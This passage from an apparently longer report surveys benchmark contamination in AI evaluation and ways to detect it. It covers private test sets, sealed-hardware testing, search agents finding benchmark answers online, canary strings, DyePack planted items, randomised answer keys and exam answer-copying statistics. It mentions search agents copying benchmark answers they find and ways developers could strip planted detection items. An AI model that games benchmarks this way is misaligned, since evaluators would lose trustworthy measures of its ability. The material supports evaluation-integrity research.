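These rules have affected which models get tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a requirement to retain users' data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model to avoid exposing its private test set. ARC Prize later scored models of this class. An article in The Decoder about a newer Anthropic model cites ARC Prize's figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3.

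Outsiders cannot see whether a developer has deleted the data. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, so it compares scores on public and semi-private tasks and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so models should score higher on the semi-private set even before a leak, and a leak would widen the gap.

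In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) take a similar approach with a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages. They keep the test items private, publish scores on a leaderboard and release only examples that are not part of the live test. By August 2026 they had tested 53 models in 82 configurations. They grade the translations with models from three providers. Unless they run those graders on their own machines, the providers receive the English source sentences even when the model under test belongs to another company.

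Gated access is a weaker form of secrecy. The owner lets people download the items after they register or accept terms of use. This keeps out web crawlers, but anyone with access can upload a copy elsewhere.

### Testing a model without giving away the items

Contracts would matter less if the developer never received the items. Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, a system that supports five arrangements differing in who has to be trusted. The times are for Llama2-7B, a small open model, on a test of 5,153 passages.

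| Arrangement | Who sees the items, besides their owner | Who sees the model's weights, besides the developer | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | The developer | Nobody | – |
| Benchmark owner runs an open model | Nobody | Everyone | – |
| Trusted third party runs the test | The third party | The third party | 0.053 s |
| Sealed hardware | Nobody | Nobody | 0.054 s |
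| Cryptographic protocol | Nobody | Nobody | 12.3 s |

With sealed hardware, the developer encrypts the model and the benchmark's owner encrypts the items, using a key that belongs to a protected part of a computer. The model and items are decrypted only inside that part, which even the company operating the machine cannot read, and only the results leave it. This protection added about 1% to the running time for Llama2-7B and at most 18% for the other three models tested.

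In the cryptographic protocol, the two sides compute the model's answers together without a shared machine, by exchanging messages that look random to each of them. The full test would take about 17.6 hours instead of under five minutes, and the two computers would exchange 199 terabytes of data. The protocol also assumes that both sides run the agreed code honestly and know the model's architecture.

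Sealed hardware is therefore the more practical choice, at least at the sizes that Rajore and colleagues tested. It almost completely prevents items from leaking through logs, but the developer has to agree to load its model into the sealed machine, which is a considerable request for a company that already offers an online service. Sealed hardware also doesn't help with items that have leaked some other way.

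### Replacing items on a schedule

ARC Prize's other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced hundreds of hand-made interactive environments in March. Replacement can also be automatic. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) describes a method that builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff, and compares the model's results on them with its results on older facts.

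A model cannot have trained on an item written after its training ended. Writing new items therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than a low exposure rate does, but only until the next model is trained. The guarantee can end sooner because, as Rajore and colleagues point out, developers update models after release, possibly with data from logged test runs.

New items also make scores harder to compare over time. Exam programmes solve this by linking old and new items to one scale. Linking should be easier with language models, because they do not tire and the same models can answer both sets. Li and colleagues use the same models in this way to put separately calibrated parts of a benchmark on a common scale. But if the models have memorised some old items and no new ones, the new set will look harder than it is. A later model that has seen neither set would then get a higher ability estimate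 from the new items than from the old. Linking therefore needs models that have seen neither set.

### Questions repeated in published reasoning

Exam programmes normally keep candidates' rough work, but to let others check their results, AI researchers often publish the reasoning that models write before answering, which may contain the question.

Publishing a model's responses can reveal benchmark questions even when the questions themselves are removed. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) describes preparing to release thousands of model responses to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions with gated access, with a code stored in place of each question. A final search for short sequences of words from the questions found 5,669 matches in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning.

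Bahuguna published derived data that reproduce the paper's numbers without the question text, and shares the full responses only on request, under the same terms as GPQA. Researchers who check only their own prompts for benchmark text will miss any that leaks through the responses. Such a leak is hard to reverse, since anyone may have copied the files by the time someone notices.

### Answers found during the test

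A model with web access may not need to have memorised anything, because it can look up the answer during the test. Invigilators can prevent an exam candidate from doing the same with a phone, but a model that searches the web is often doing what the test allows.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark on the dataset site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions. Users of the site had uploaded some of these copies, including the answers, without access restrictions. In one published example, an agent replaced its own wrong answer with the one it had found.

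Questions with findable answers may also be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it changes the total HLE score by only about half a point. But Hugging Face is only one site, and answers may appear on others. Limiting searches to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered HLE scores, which is consistent with this, although the limit can also exclude legitimate information on newer pages.

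Answers to older benchmarks are easier to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions, using the first 150 characters of each. The correct answer appeared in the top five results for 25.3% of them. A short answer can appear by chance, so the more cautious figure is 13.8%, the share of questions for which the results also contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

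Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, followed an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, step by step through six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. Just before it found such a page, 19% of its provisional answers were correct, counting a missing answer as wrong, and one step later 79% were correct. Some sites listed the answer options in a different order, which at first led the agent to choose the wrong option.

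The effect on the overall score was smaller. Search raised the agent's accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. Without the 507 questions whose answers the agent found, its accuracy with search was still about 85%, so copied answers probably explain only a small part of the gain. The automatic check misses some leaks. It caught 83% of them on the one benchmark where people verified its recall.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches returned no benchmark-related site (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three questions, which can account for at most two points of the difference. The rest may come from the questions themselves.

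Finding an answer online also adds little when the model can answer correctly without it. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Search agents can still find benchmark answers when restricted to reliable sources. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no MedQA answers but found answers to 78% of PubMedQA questions, which come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents, which would work if someone first removed the benchmark and its sources from the collection.

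Evaluators can also inspect the agent's logs afterwards. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a check for ten-token sequences that appeared in both the pages an agent had retrieved and the correct solution. The check found none in 50 cases across two benchmarks. This is reassuring, but the true rate of such matches could still be as high as about 6%, and the check would miss a reworded solution.

### What secrecy costs

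Secret items are harder for outsiders to check, so an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key can go unnoticed for longer. Other researchers also cannot repeat the test. Publishing an agent's full logs helps with checking but can spread the items, as Han and colleagues warned when they released theirs for auditing.

ARC Prize tries to make up for this with published testing code, public tasks that anyone can run, and a panel of three outside academics who review its scoring methods, data security and publication standards, but not every result. The panel offers some protection against a badly designed procedure, but less against a faulty item. Rajore and colleagues propose that auditors check the quality of private items using the same sealed hardware or cryptography that protects the items during a test. An owner can also publish a set of items after replacing it, so anyone can look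 for errors without harming the current test.

Secrecy also lets the owner decide whose models are tested. ARC Prize chooses the models for its verified leaderboard, and commercial services qualify only if they earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that such companies need models that work well for customers, so they have less incentive to tune them to a benchmark. Smaller developers can submit to a separate community leaderboard, whose results ARC Prize does not normally verify. It may select exceptional open-source entries for verification and reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost. Some AI companies donate to ARC Prize, which says that donors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks.

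Rajore and colleagues argue that better technology could widen access instead. Many companies keep their own benchmarks secret for competitive reasons. If competitors could test their models on each other's benchmarks without revealing the items or the weights, researchers could learn from tests that are now closed to them. Even with this technology, companies would have to agree to take part.

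## What can seeded items and wrong answer keys show?

Exposure control and secrecy make a leak less likely, but they can't detect one. A test's owner can do that by planting seeded items, which are designed to reveal prior knowledge. Some are new questions that no candidate can have seen, so anyone who knew the rest of the test in advance should do much worse on them. Others have a deliberately wrong answer in the key, so people who rely on a stolen key give answers they would be unlikely to reach on their own.

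### New questions among old ones

Exam programmes have a steady supply of unscored items because new questions need a trial before they count. Prometric's *Reasons for Pretesting* describes trialling them either in a separate test, usually taken by volunteers, or within the live exam. Items embedded in the live exam can also serve as a security check as long as they haven't leaked.

Smith and Davis-Becker (2011), in *Detecting Suspect Examinees*, tested seeded items on an international certification exam that had clearly leaked. Many candidates got nearly all of its 40 questions right in under nine minutes, although at the median time of 43 seconds per question the exam would take almost half an hour. The programme gave 642 candidates the 40 scored items plus 25 "security items", drawn at random from a bank of 61 new ones. Smith and Davis-Becker used the one-parameter IRT model to estimate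 each candidate's ability twice, once from each set.

Candidates were flagged if their ability was more than 3 units higher on the scored items than on the new ones and the probability of such a gap was below 1 in 10,000. A 3-unit gap is the difference between a 50% and a 95% chance of answering the same item correctly. The rule flagged 124 candidates, or 19%.

Few programmes can add 25 items to a 40-item exam, so Smith and Davis-Becker repeated the analysis with fewer new items. The table shows the results when they used only the easiest new items each candidate had received and relaxed the probability limit to 1 in 200. They report errors as a share of all candidates, but the table gives them as shares of the 124 candidates originally flagged and of the other 518.

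| New items used | Share of the 124 missed | Share of the other 518 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 41% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 21% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 5% | 5.6% |

Five items were too few to flag anyone at this limit. The percentages also measure agreement with the 25-item rule, not whether the flags were correct, since nobody knows which candidates had seen the questions. If the 25-item rule wrongly flagged an honest candidate, a shorter test that flagged the same candidate counts as a success in the table.

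Others have found even more widespread cheating with the same approach. In *Caveon Speaks Out on IT Exam Security*, Maynes describes an exam that 93% of 598 candidates passed. Nearly all of those who passed would have failed if graded on the unscored items seeded into the exam, and Maynes estimates that only 7% of the passes were legitimate. The account gives no error rates. Caveon also sells test security services, so it benefits if cheating looks widespread.

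### Trojan horse items

Maynes also describes "Trojan horse" items, which are unscored and have a wrong answer in the official key. Testing software encrypts the key and never shows it to candidates or test centre staff. Someone who gives the planted wrong answer to several of these items has therefore probably used a stolen key, decrypted from the exam files. According to Maynes, more than 20% of candidates may use stolen keys on some popular certifications. EMC, a data storage company, added such items to its certification exams and reviewed all results monthly.

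An exam needs enough Trojan horse items to catch candidates who remember the stolen key imperfectly. Suppose it has six, an honest candidate has a 10% chance of giving the planted answer to each, and the programme flags anyone who gives at least four. It would then flag about 0.13% of honest candidates, compared with 90% of candidates who have an 80% chance of remembering each stolen answer.

Trojan horse items catch people who use the key, but not people who obtained only the questions and worked out the answers at home. New questions can catch both groups. But there are more possible innocent explanations for a poor score on new questions, such as that they cover a topic the candidate did not study.

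### Mistakes in leaked keys

Candidates who reconstruct a leaked test often have to write their own answer key, and their mistakes can reveal what they did. *A Statistical Procedure for Testing Unusually Frequent Exactly Matching Responses* (Haberman and Lee, 2017) develops a method for finding such keys from candidates' answers and applies it to a testing programme. An ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Detecting Unusually Frequent Exactly Matching and Nearly Matching* (Haberman, Lee and colleagues, 2022), sets out the steps.

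The software first looks for candidates who gave exactly the same answer to every question, including the ones they got wrong. An IRT model estimates the probability that so many candidates would match by chance. The software multiplies that probability by the number of candidates examined, to allow for the many patterns it has checked. If the result is still very small, it treats the shared pattern as a circulated key. The patent suggests setting near-perfect patterns aside, because strong candidates often match by answering correctly.

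The software then scores all the other tests twice, once with the official key and once with the circulated one. Only items on which the keys differ can make the two scores differ. Suppose the keys differ on six of 50 items, and a candidate gives the circulated answer to five of those and the official answer to one. The circulated key gives a score four points higher. The model calculates how often an honest candidate would score that much higher with the circulated key.

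*Using Item Scores and Distractors to Detect Item Compromise and Preknowledge* (Gorney, Wollack and colleagues, 2023) likewise uses both candidates' scores and the wrong options they choose.

This method fails when the leaked key has no mistakes, because candidates who use it look very able. Similarly, if a language model has memorised a correct benchmark key, its answers alone do not distinguish it from a model that can solve every item, unless the key includes answers that no model could work out from the items.

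### Canary strings

The simplest thing to seed is a canary string, a long random identifier that a benchmark's owner puts in the published files. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), for example, included one when they released a corrected benchmark of word meanings in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*.

Developers can search their training data for a canary string and remove any file that contains it. An investigator can also give a finished model the beginning of the string and ask for the rest. If the rest includes 16 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of getting them all right by luck is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 quintillion, so a model that completes the string was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

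A model that reproduces a benchmark's canary string may have learned it from a paper or forum post about the benchmark rather than from the benchmark itself. Owners also usually put the same string in every file, so the training data may contain it hundreds of times and each item only once. The model could then reproduce the string but none of the answers.

A model that fails to complete the canary string may still have trained on the items. People who copy questions into a quiz site or blog post usually omit the canary, so these copies pass the developer's filter, and testing for the string can't reveal that a model trained on them. The model may also have trained on the string too few times to memorise it, or have learned not to repeat it.

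### DyePack

Canaries require a model to recite text, whereas *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plants a response pattern that shows up in ordinary multiple-choice answers. The method is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

Before release, the benchmark's owner chooses several short phrases that can be added to any question, such as "Find the hidden gem!" For each phrase, the owner picks a random answer letter as its target, adds the phrase to a set of planted items, and publishes them with the target letter as the answer, whether or not it is correct. In the experiments, planted items made up a tenth of the published file.

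To test a model, the owner needs only its answers to the planted questions. For each phrase, the owner finds the letter the model chose most often and counts a match if that letter is the target. The model therefore does not have to give the target answer every time. In one test, a contaminated version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the target answer to only 77% of the planted questions and still matched both phrases.

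The false-positive rate follows from the random draw. A model that never trained on the file may well have favourite letters, but the draw took no account of them. With ten options, each phrase therefore has a 1/10 chance of matching a clean model's favourite, independently of the other phrases. The number of matches follows the binomial distribution, and with eight phrases the chance of at least four is

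P = Σ C(8, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁸⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 4 to 8

where C(8, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of eight. The chance of exactly four matches is 0.459%, of exactly five 0.041%, and of six or more 0.002%. The total is 0.502%. Cheng and colleagues print 5.02% for this case, but their own formula gives the smaller number.

The method was tested on five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on the published file for a single pass and compared with the original. The tests used parts of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (ten options) and Big-Bench-Hard (seven options), and Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. For Alpaca, the targets were ten ways of starting a reply: nine set phrases, such as "Ah, an interesting one!", and a tenth category for any other opening.

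| Data, with eight planted phrases | Matches in contaminated models | Matches in clean models | Chance of the weakest contaminated result in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.000073% |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca | 4 to 8 | 0 | 0.502% |
| MMLU-Pro mixed with other data | 5 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.043% |

A rule of at least four matches would have flagged all 20 contaminated versions and none of the clean ones. The weakest result was Llama-2-7B's four matches on Alpaca, where the other four models matched all eight phrases. One phrase would not have been enough, because in the one-phrase test on MMLU-Pro, all five contaminated models matched, but so did two of the five clean ones.

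The method also works better on larger benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues built 21 MMLU-Pro subsets of different sizes and found that the number of phrases that gave the strongest evidence was generally higher for larger subsets. This makes sense if each phrase needs a certain number of planted items before the model learns it.

These results provide little evidence about benchmarks that enter a model's training data earlier, during pre-training. Even the mixed training data came to only 1.6 million tokens, and Cheng and colleagues lacked the computing power to try 10 to 20 billion. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, and a planted habit may fade over that much training, as the gain from seeing benchmark items faded in experiments by Bordt and colleagues. If so, a model could pass the test even if its developer had trained it on the whole file.

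The false-positive rate also applies to one clean model at a time. The owner draws the targets only once, and clean models often respond in similar ways, so false positives can occur together. On Alpaca, for instance, nearly every clean model will start its reply with something other than the nine set phrases. If the draw made "any other opening" the target for four of the eight phrases, the test would flag almost all clean models. The chance of such a draw is only 0.5%, but when it happens, a second flagged model adds hardly any evidence to the first. An owner can largely avoid this problem by running the test on a few models that finished training before the benchmark existed.

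### Choosing at random among correct answers

DyePack puts wrong answers into a public file. Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed a way to add randomness using only correct answers. The benchmark's owner rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers and publishes only one of them, chosen at random.

For example, a question might ask for 7 × 8 and tell the model to add either 0 or 1 at random. Both 56 and 57 are correct, but the benchmark's owner picks one at random, say 57, as the only answer in the key. A model that can solve every question still has only a 50% chance of giving the listed answer, even if it always adds 0. A model that has not memorised the key should therefore not score much above 50% on a benchmark of such questions.

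On 100 questions, the chance that a perfect solver scores at least 65 is

P = Σ C(100, i) × 0.5¹⁰⁰, summed over i = 65 to 100

which is about 0.18%. For a weaker solver the chance is lower still. A score of 65 would therefore be good evidence that the model had seen the key.

With 100 questions, the test will usually miss a perfect solver that has memorised 20 of the listed answers. The model gets those 20 and about half of the other 80, for an expected score of 60, and reaches the limit of 65 only about 16% of the time. If it has memorised 40 answers, the power rises to about 92%. A longer benchmark also increases the power. With 1,000 questions and the same false-positive rate, the limit is about 546, and a model that has memorised a fifth of the answers will almost always reach it.

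A weaker model can memorise answers and still score below the cap. A model that solves 60% of the questions should score about 30 out of 100. If it also memorises 20 listed answers, its expected score rises to 44, which is still below 50. The benchmark's owner can check for this by looking only at the questions to which the model gave one of the correct answers. A model that hasn't memorised the key should match it on about half of those, however able it is. The model that memorised 20 answers would give a correct answer to about 68 questions and match the key on about 44 of them, and a match rate at least that high happens by chance only about 1% of the time.

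The method makes scores less precise. A model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points on 100 ordinary questions. With two correct answers per question, it scores about 45%, and doubling that score to estimate the true accuracy gives a standard error of about 10 points. The benchmark would need 11 times as many questions to be as precise as before. The owner can avoid this loss by privately accepting either answer, but outsiders who have only the published key cannot. Many questions are also hard to rewrite this way, since the extra step must not change what the question tests.

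### Mistakes already in the key

Most existing benchmarks contain no planted items, but many have mistakes in their answer keys. These mistakes can survive for a long time because a garbled key looks as valid as a correct one, as *Miskey Cues* points out. Each mistake works a little like a Trojan horse item, since a model that has memorised the key will repeat its wrong answer and a model that works out the answer will not.

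The "edit_only" parameter in SWE-bench Verified is a similar case. A programmer could fix the bug correctly without using that name and still fail the tests, so GPT-5.2's mention of the name was more suspicious than a correct fix would have been.

Philippov and colleagues recently corrected many labels in an existing benchmark. The task is to choose the meaning of a word in a sentence from a list of dictionary senses, for instance whether "bank" means an institution or the side of a river. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed them independently. If at least two agreed, their verdict stood. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer.

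The leading models scored around 95% against the corrected labels, and the best reached 95.6%. Philippov and colleagues argue that the old labels penalised correct answers and that, when scores are this high, such errors decide the rankings. If models' answers move towards the corrected labels, the models are probably working out the word's meaning, because a model that reproduced the old file from memory would repeat its mistakes.

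This is only moderate evidence against memorisation. An overall score of 95% covers all the items, but the useful figure is how often a model chose the old label on the 211 changed items. The corrected items may also be the ones that models were least likely to have memorised, because if the models on the panel had memorised a wrong label, they would have agreed with it and the item would have been less likely to look suspicious. Some of the corrections are also open to dispute. On the hard items, the three reviewers' agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

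Agreement with a wrong label does not prove memorisation either, because mistakes in a key are rarely random. The person who wrote the key may have chosen the same tempting option that misleads a model, or may have relied on a faulty textbook that the model also learned from. Labelling habits can also carry over from one dataset to another. When Philippov and colleagues corrected the labels in SemCor, a separate collection used for training, three older systems retrained on it improved by several points on tests whose labels had not changed. These systems had evidently learned some wrong answers from the original SemCor labels, without seeing the tests.

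Suppose a benchmark has 50 four-option items whose keyed answers are wrong. A model answers 40 of them correctly, and eight of its ten wrong answers match the key. If the keyed answers are tempting errors that attract 80% of all wrong answers, a clean model with ten wrong answers would match the key on at least eight of them about 68% of the time, so the result would be unremarkable.

If the owner had instead chosen each wrong answer in the key at random from the three wrong options, a model that had not seen the key would have a 1/3 chance of matching it on each of its ten wrong answers, however tempting some options are. The chance of at least eight matches would fall to 0.3%. Random choice rules out both innocent explanations, a common misconception and a faulty textbook, because neither is connected to which wrong answer was drawn. For much the same reason, Singh's LeakScale experiment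 used registry values that nobody could work out. Exam programmes could get the same protection by drawing the wrong answers for their Trojan horse items at random.

### How seeds get lost or removed

An owner has to plant seeds before releasing the benchmark. DyePack and randomised answers can therefore protect a new benchmark or a new version of an old one, but they cannot show whether a model trained on the original MMLU. Investigators have only the accidental errors in MMLU to test for that.

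Developers can also remove seeds. In a benchmark of 5,000 items with eight planted phrases, each phrase would appear about 60 times, and a simple search for repeated sentences would find it. A developer could also find the wrong answers by using strong models to check the labels in its training data, as Philippov and colleagues did for their benchmark, and then discard the planted items while keeping the genuine ones. Cheng and colleagues accept that developers may be able to remove the planted habits, but argue that the extra work would discourage cheating. Randomised correct answers are harder to filter out by checking labels, because every listed answer is valid.

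If the owner keeps the planted items secret, they are harder to remove, but honest users can't leave them out of the score. If a tenth of the items have targets chosen at random from ten options, a clean model with a true accuracy of 80% will score about 73%. A model that has learned the targets can gain up to nine points over the clean model from the planted items alone. Publishing a list of the planted items lets users correct their scores, but developers can use the same list to filter the items out.

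Seeds also miss items that reached the training data by another route. A model may have been trained on the AIME problems from the mathematics site where the benchmark's makers found them, which contains no planted phrases. An owner who gives out files on request could at least find out which copy leaked by drawing different DyePack targets for each recipient. Eight phrases with ten options each allow 100 million combinations. According to Maynes, Caveon similarly made small edits to some clients' exams so that it could tell who had stolen the content and when.

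A clear match shows that the model trained on the planted items, and probably on the file that contained them, but not which genuine items it remembers or how much remembering them raised its score. In the DyePack experiments, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the genuine MMLU-Pro items rose from 16% to around 60% after one pass through the file. But in a few tests on smaller subsets, stronger models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B learned the planted answers while their accuracy on the genuine items stayed the same or fell slightly.

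## How does Wollack's omega detect copying between examinees?

An answer-copying index measures whether two candidates agree too often to have worked independently. Unlike seeded items, it needs no preparation, because investigators can calculate it from the answers to any multiple-choice exam. Working out how much agreement to expect is hard, because two honest candidates who know the subject well will give the same answer to most items.

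### From shared mistakes to omega

The earliest methods avoided this problem by counting only identical wrong answers. In 1927 Bird studied a 149-item exam in which a supervisor had noticed four candidates behaving suspiciously. Random pairs of other candidates shared an average of four wrong answers, while the suspects shared 17, 25, 28 and 31. Three of the four confessed when shown the evidence.

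Bird's baseline came from candidates with scores similar to the suspects', because people who make more mistakes also share more of them. Some later methods instead calculated a baseline by treating all wrong options as equally attractive. This was less accurate, since many items have one wrong option that most people who miss the item choose. Angoff (1972), in *The Development of Statistical Indices for Detecting Cheaters*, returned to real data, using pairs of answer sheets from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Two of the three samples contained only candidates who could not have copied from one another.

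The K index, which ETS uses, also counts shared mistakes. *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics* explains that the index takes all candidates with as many wrong answers as the suspect and averages the number of the source's mistakes they share. Suppose the source made 20 mistakes and these candidates share five of them on average. The chance of sharing any one mistake is then 5/20 = 0.25. If the suspect shares 12, the binomial distribution gives a probability of about 0.09% for at least that many matches.

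*Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) found that K tends to overstate the probability of the agreement arising by chance. *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying* (Sotaridona and Meijer) likewise found fewer false positives in simulations than the chosen limit allowed. But K cannot detect copying from someone who made no mistakes, and it has little power if the source made only a few. For example, if the source made three mistakes and the suspect had a 0.25 chance of sharing each one, the suspect would still share all three by chance 1.6% of the time.

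*Indices of Cheating on Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, Tideman and Watts, 1977) introduced indices that also use correct answers. One of them, g2, uses candidates' total scores to estimate the suspect's chance of choosing each of the source's answers, right or wrong, and compares the expected number of matches with the actual number. In 1997 the testing researcher James Wollack kept this comparison but took the chances from an IRT model, and called the result omega (ω).

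### The nominal response model

The IRT models used so far in exposure control give only the chance of a correct answer. Omega also needs the chance of each wrong one. The nominal response model, which Bock introduced in 1972, gives a candidate of ability θ the following chance of choosing option v on item i:

P(v) = exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / Σ exp(ξₕ + λₕθ), summed over all options h of the item

The intercept ξ sets how popular an option is in general, and the slope λ sets how its popularity changes with ability. The correct option usually has the highest slope. Take an item with four options:

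| Option | ξ | λ | Chance at ability −1 | Chance at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | 1 | 8% | 51% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 35% | 31% |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 35% | 11% |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 21% | 7% |

Option B attracts both the stronger and the weaker candidate, whereas C and D mainly attract the weaker one. It is therefore not unusual for two strong candidates to choose B, but it would be more surprising if both chose D.

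### Calculating omega

The investigator first fits the model to all candidates' answers, which gives the intercepts and slopes of every item and an estimate of the suspect's ability. The investigator then treats the source's answers as fixed and finds the suspect's probability pᵢ of giving the same answer to each item i. For a suspect with an ability of 1, p on the item above is 0.07 if the source chose D and 0.51 if the source chose A.

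The sum of these chances is the expected number of matches. With h for the actual number, Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, give the formula as

ω = (h − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches when the suspect works independently. Every match adds 1 − pᵢ to the numerator, so a match on D adds 0.93 and a match on A adds 0.49. Omega uses all the answers but gives more weight to unusual ones.

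Suppose a test has 40 items. On 20 of them the suspect has a 0.6 chance of matching the source, and on the other 20 a 0.3 chance. The expected number of matches is 20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 18. The variance is 20 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. If the suspect matches the source on 30 items, omega is (30 − 18)/3 = 4.

For a long test, omega approximately follows the standard normal distribution when nobody has copied, so a value of 4 or more has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09, which in this example means at least 28 matches.

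### The generalised binomial test

The normal distribution is an approximation, because the number of matches is a whole number and its distribution may be lopsided. Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) proposed calculating the exact distribution instead. Their generalised binomial test works like an ordinary binomial test, except that each item can have its own chance of a match. In the example above, it gives a probability of about 1 in 18,000 for 30 or more matches. The normal approximation makes the result look almost twice as rare, though both methods would flag the pair at the 0.1% limit.

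The exact method can also show how much copying a test would detect. A copied item matches with probability 1, and the other items keep their usual probabilities. If the suspect copies ten answers, spread evenly over the two groups of items, the probability of reaching 28 matches is about 6%, and it rises to about 76% if the suspect copies 20.

These figures assume that the suspect's estimated ability stays the same. In practice, copied correct answers raise that estimate, which raises the expected number of matches and makes copying harder to detect. The effect seems to be small. According to Sunbul and Yormaz, Wollack and Cohen found that omega had slightly less power with estimated abilities than with true ones when the sample had 100 candidates, and no less power when it had 500.

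### Who copied from whom

Omega is a conditional index, meaning that it takes the source's answers as given. A symmetric index instead treats both candidates' answers as uncertain. Its chance of a match is the probability that both choose A, plus the probability that both choose B, and so on. For the item in the table, with one candidate of ability 1 and one of ability −1, this is

0.51 × 0.08 + 0.31 × 0.35 + 0.11 × 0.35 + 0.07 × 0.21 = 0.20

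The result of Wollack's omega depends on which candidate is treated as the suspected copier, so the index may flag one candidate as having copied from another without flagging the reverse.

In *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, Romero, Riascos and Jara (2018) recommend the symmetric version when two candidates may have worked together. They consider the conditional version more suitable when one may have copied without the other's cooperation.

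### Why it makes sense to count matches

For decades, researchers designed answer-copying indices by intuition and compared them in simulations. Romero and colleagues supplied a theoretical justification based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. According to the lemma, the most powerful test at a given false-positive rate flags the results with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first.

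Suppose a test has three items, each with a 1/2 chance of a match without copying, and we want to know whether the suspect copied the first one. If the suspect didn't copy, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three matches are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Copying guarantees a match on the first item, which changes the probabilities to 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The likelihood ratios of copying to no copying are therefore 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. They rise with the number of matches, so the best rule is to flag the suspect when that number is high enough.

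To show that this always holds, let g(x) be the probability of x matches on all the items except the first, and let π be the chance that the first item matches without copying. The likelihood ratio for x matches is

g(x − 1) / (π × g(x − 1) + (1 − π) × g(x))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by g(x − 1) shows that the ratio rises with x if g(x)/g(x − 1) falls as x increases. Wang had proved in 1993 that g(x)/g(x − 1) never rises with x for the number of matches on independent items, whatever the chance of a match on each item. Romero and colleagues then extended the argument from one copied item to any number of them.

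The best rule is to flag pairs with too many matches, regardless of which items the suspect copied or how many. This rule is therefore "uniformly most powerful", which means that no other rule with the same false-positive rate is more likely to detect any pattern of copying.

This applies only to rules that use the number of matches and nothing else. An investigator who suspects that someone copied the last ten items would do better to look at those ten, but no single rule that focuses on particular items is best against every pattern of copying. The proof also assumes that the chance of a match on each item is known. In practice investigators have to estimate these chances, and the proof does not show which model to use.

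### False positives in Colombian school exams

Romero and colleagues compared models using answers from 12 national exams that Colombian fifth and ninth graders took in 2009. The exams covered mathematics, language and science, and each had 36 to 54 questions. Between about 45,000 and 405,000 pupils took each exam.

For each exam they drew 100,000 pairs of pupils who sat in different rooms and could not have copied from each other, so any flagged pair was a false positive. They tested omega and a rival index, gamma, which Wesolowsky developed in 2000 from the work of Frary and colleagues. Gamma estimates a candidate's chance of answering an item correctly from the share of all candidates who got it right, adjusted to fit the candidate's own score. The table gives the lowest and highest false-positive rates across the 12 exams. The intended rate was one false flag per 1,000 pairs.

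| Index | False flags per 1,000 pairs, exact calculation | False flags per 1,000 pairs, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, symmetric | 0.42–1.22 | 0.23–0.99 |
| Omega, conditional | 1.28–1.61 | 0.52–1.07 |
| Gamma, symmetric | 0.66–2.15 | 0.41–1.69 |
| Gamma, conditional | 1.70–2.59 | 0.76–1.53 |

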